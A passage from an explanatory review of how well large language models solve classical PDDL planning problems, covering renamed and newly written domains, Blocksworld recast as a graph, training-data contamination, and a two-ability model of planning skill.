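The four unidentified domains are therefore the better test. Gemini solved only four fewer problems in one of them and one fewer in each of the other three. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that recalling domains does not fully explain its ability. The next table gives the totals for both groups of domains, including those for the other two models, whose reasoning they did not check for recognition.

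| Model | Domains Gemini identified: ordinary → random names | Lost | Domains Gemini did not identify: ordinary → random names | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 7% | 141 → 134 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 41% | 132 → 109 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 76% | 107 → 81 | 24% |

Gemini lost seven problems in each group, so it did not need to identify a domain in order to plan in it. If it had, its score in the second group should have fallen sharply.

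Recognising four of the renamed domains may still have helped Gemini. Renaming hurt GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 far more in those four domains than in the others. These may be the domains where names help most, and Gemini might have lost many more problems there if it hadn't recognised them. Gemini's small loss in the other domains can't settle this, because the other models also lost less there.

The result also doesn't rule out familiarity that never appears in the written reasoning. Gemini could apply a habit it learned from thousands of lift problems without writing the word "lift". It could also have seen the general pattern of fetching and delivering in so many forms that it doesn't link the pattern to any single domain. A stricter test would change a rule as well as the names, as with Gupta and Nau's limited table.

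### Blocksworld as a graph

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) disguises Blocksworld in another way, by turning it into an abstract problem about rewriting a graph. The table becomes a central point, and each tower becomes a branch leading away from it. The two versions are formally equivalent, but nothing in the graph version suggests stacking or gravity. The prompt gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules and one solved example.

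In the main experiment, the goal was to build a single tower from blocks that started in separate towers. With the ordinary version, Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks. With the graph version, it also found shortest plans, but it began to fail at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. LAMA failed or produced increasingly wasteful plans from about 25 goal blocks on, but it had 60 seconds per problem, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

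Shortest plans are easy to find in this experiment, because no two goal blocks start in the same tower and the lowest one already stands on the table. If d(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and there are n goal blocks, the shortest plan has

C = Σ 2d(b) + 2(n − 1)

actions. Every covering block goes to the table, which takes two actions, and every goal block except the lowest then takes two more. With 100 goal blocks, each under three others, that makes 600 + 198 = 798 actions. The plan is long, but a model that clears and stacks in the obvious order never has to choose between alternatives.

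When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, this routine no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. The researchers think Gemini had learned the simple strategy and falls back on a wasteful one when the simple one doesn't fit.

These percentages also seem inconsistent with the paper's statement that Gemini's successful plans are strictly optimal in length. If Gemini solved 58% of the original problems and 21% optimally, nearly two-thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary.

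The paper also misreports two numbers from a 2026 paper by Corrêa and colleagues as frontier models' results. It says the models solved Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks and wrote plans of up to 1,194 steps, but 477 is the size of the largest problem in the test and 1,194 is the length of the longest plan that LAMA found.

### What "out-of-distribution" can mean here

Google and OpenAI haven't published what Gemini and GPT-5 were trained on. So, unlike in a fine-tuning experiment, outsiders can't tell whether a Blocksworld problem with 300 blocks is out-of-distribution for these models.

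The 360 problems are certainly new, which rules out memorised answers. None of the eight domains appears in the prompt's two solved examples, although Transport is close to Logistics. But the domains are not new to the models. The competition's domain files and programs that generate problems for them are both public. A company could use these to train a model on any number of similar problems, with a validator supplying the reward.

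Google's researchers had already fine-tuned a Gemini model on tens of thousands of planning problems in 2024. It is not publicly known whether the released models were trained on any such data. If they were, Gemini's 245 should be compared with the 82.9% that Belcamino and colleagues' small model scored in its ten training domains, rather than with its zero in two new ones. Training on randomly renamed problems would also explain why renaming lowers the Gemini models' scores so little. There is no evidence that Google did this, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

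The largest problems probably test whether a model can extend what it knows, because a plan with hundreds of actions is longer than almost anything a textbook would print. This argument is weaker if the company generated its own training problems, since a generator can produce large problems as easily as small ones.

Dates are more reliable, because a domain written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data, whatever the company used.

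### Two newly written domains

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues wrote two such domains for *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026). In LoadBalancing, the planner assigns internet traffic to servers with limited capacity and switches servers and services on or off. In Hospital, it places patients in suitable wards, and every transfer leaves a dirty bed behind. The benchmark also includes Blocksworld, Gripper and Logistics. Each domain has ten problems, two of which have no solution.

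The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. None is a reasoning model, and all were well behind the frontier by 2026. The two OpenAI models date from mid-2024, so they can't have trained on domains that appeared in 2026. The models received the rules in English without a solved example, and VAL checked their plans against a hidden PDDL version.

Each model was tested with six prompting methods, ranging from a plain request to an elaborate search over partial plans. The table shows the results on solvable problems when the model had to write the whole plan in advance. The middle columns show averages over all 24 combinations of model and prompting method.

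| Domain | Actions in shortest plans | Legal plans (%) | Valid plans (%) | Best combination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoadBalancing (new) | 3–8 | 67.2 | 55.7 | 87.5 |
| Gripper | 5–29 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 4–14 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 62.5 |
| Logistics | 9–63 | 41.1 | 30.2 | 100 |
| Hospital (new) | 2–11 | 28.1 | 27.6 | 50 |

Of the two new domains, one was the easiest of the five and the other was the hardest, so novelty alone didn't make a domain difficult. The best combination of model and prompt was GPT-4o asked to think step by step, which solved 31 of the 40 solvable problems. This is good evidence that a general language model can plan in a domain it has never seen, at least when the plans are short. The small fine-tuned models, by contrast, mostly scored zero in new domains.

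These models also failed differently from some of the fine-tuned ones. In Hospital, almost every legal plan reached the goal, and the models failed because they broke a rule along the way. In new domains, some of the fine-tuned models instead wrote legal plans that didn't reach the goal. Perhaps a large model can already work out how to move a patient to another ward but fails to keep track of which beds are dirty.

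That advantage is also the main limit of the evidence. The rules were new to the models, but servers, patients and beds were familiar, and the action names kept their meaning. Nobody seems to have tested the same two domains with random names, or with a strong reasoning model. The short plans also limit the evidence because plan length and novelty vary together here, and eight problems per domain are too few to separate their effects.

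The randomly generated domains of *Reasoning Core* come closer to the missing test. Their actions and facts have names like "action_0" and "fluent_0", and they aren't based on any everyday scenario. In September 2025, its developers tested GPT-5 on 200 problems of each type at each of two difficulty levels. They report that every type, including planning, was a challenge. But they ran GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, so the result doesn't show how well it would do with more reasoning. A random domain can also be very easy. In the printed example, the only action has no preconditions, and the model just has to apply it to two objects.

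Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also let the models act one step at a time, with tools for looking at the current state. The best success rate fell from 77.5% to 40%, even though a model could still write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The models checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and an illegal action ended the attempt.

The models were even worse at recognising unsolvable problems, which they did in 32 of 360 attempts. A complete planner can prove that no plan exists, given enough time. A model's success on solvable problems doesn't show whether it can recognise unsolvable ones.

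### One planning ability or two?

A score for whole plans also doesn't show which part of planning is hard for a model. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the parts separately, using 1,040 questions about 13 PDDL domains, with 130 questions of each of eight types. Some types concern single steps, such as which actions are legal now or what an action changes. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as which facts must be true at some point in every plan. Planning researchers call these facts landmarks. In the three-block instance, B being clear is a landmark, because C has to go on B and A is in the way.

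The team tested models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. They then asked whether one ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers, using a method from educational testing. In the version that fitted best, model i answers question j correctly with probability

p = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

θᵢ₁ and θᵢ₂ are the model's two abilities, and bⱼ₁ and bⱼ₂ are the question's difficulty for each. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model that is 2 points above the difficulty on the first and 1 point below it on the second has a probability of 0.88 × 0.27, or about 0.24, of answering correctly.

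Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which mostly concerns single steps, but hardly changed the second, which concerns what can and can't be reached. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly judged plans in 93% of cases and worked out the effects of actions in 76%. It scored 57% on reachable facts, 54% on landmarks and 7% on reachable actions.

This resembles the gap that Emami and colleagues found between knowing the legal actions and choosing one that leads to the goal. It might also help explain why the frontier models did well in Spanner, where a routine is enough, and trailed the planners in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the goal unreachable. The results in Miconic and Floortile fit that explanation less well.

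The scale for the second ability may partly measure how well a model produces an answer without a list of options. Listing every legal action involves only single steps, yet it was harder on this scale than questions about reachable facts or landmarks. On questions about reachable actions, models using step-by-step reasoning were 63% accurate when they only had to answer yes or no, but 3% accurate when they had to produce the answer themselves.

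Huang and colleagues also put a complete, correct list of what was reachable into the prompt. If the models can use such a list but not produce one, as the paper argues, all three types of question should become easier. For Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy rose from 57% to 70% on reachable facts, fell from 54% to 52% on landmarks, and rose from 7% to 10% on reachable actions, where the gain was about four more correct answers. The evidence for the paper's explanation is therefore good for reachable facts but weak for landmarks and reachable actions.

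The study also doesn't show whether the strongest models share the weakness, because it left out proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The team acknowledges that larger models might behave differently.

### Models released since

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in the comparison with classical planners. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6-Sol has written provably correct programs for twelve planning domains, but that is a different task from writing plans. As of early December 2026, GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5 appear to have no published results on writing plans for PDDL problems, with either ordinary or random names.

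*WorldLeague* (2026) tests some of these models on other kinds of planning, with goals in physical environments including navigation, rearranging shapes and remembering earlier events. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved 13 of 60 goals, GPT-6.1-Sol 9 and GPT-6-Astra 8. These low scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on the 360 competition problems, because a model can have a good plan and still fail by misjudging a distance or misreading an image.
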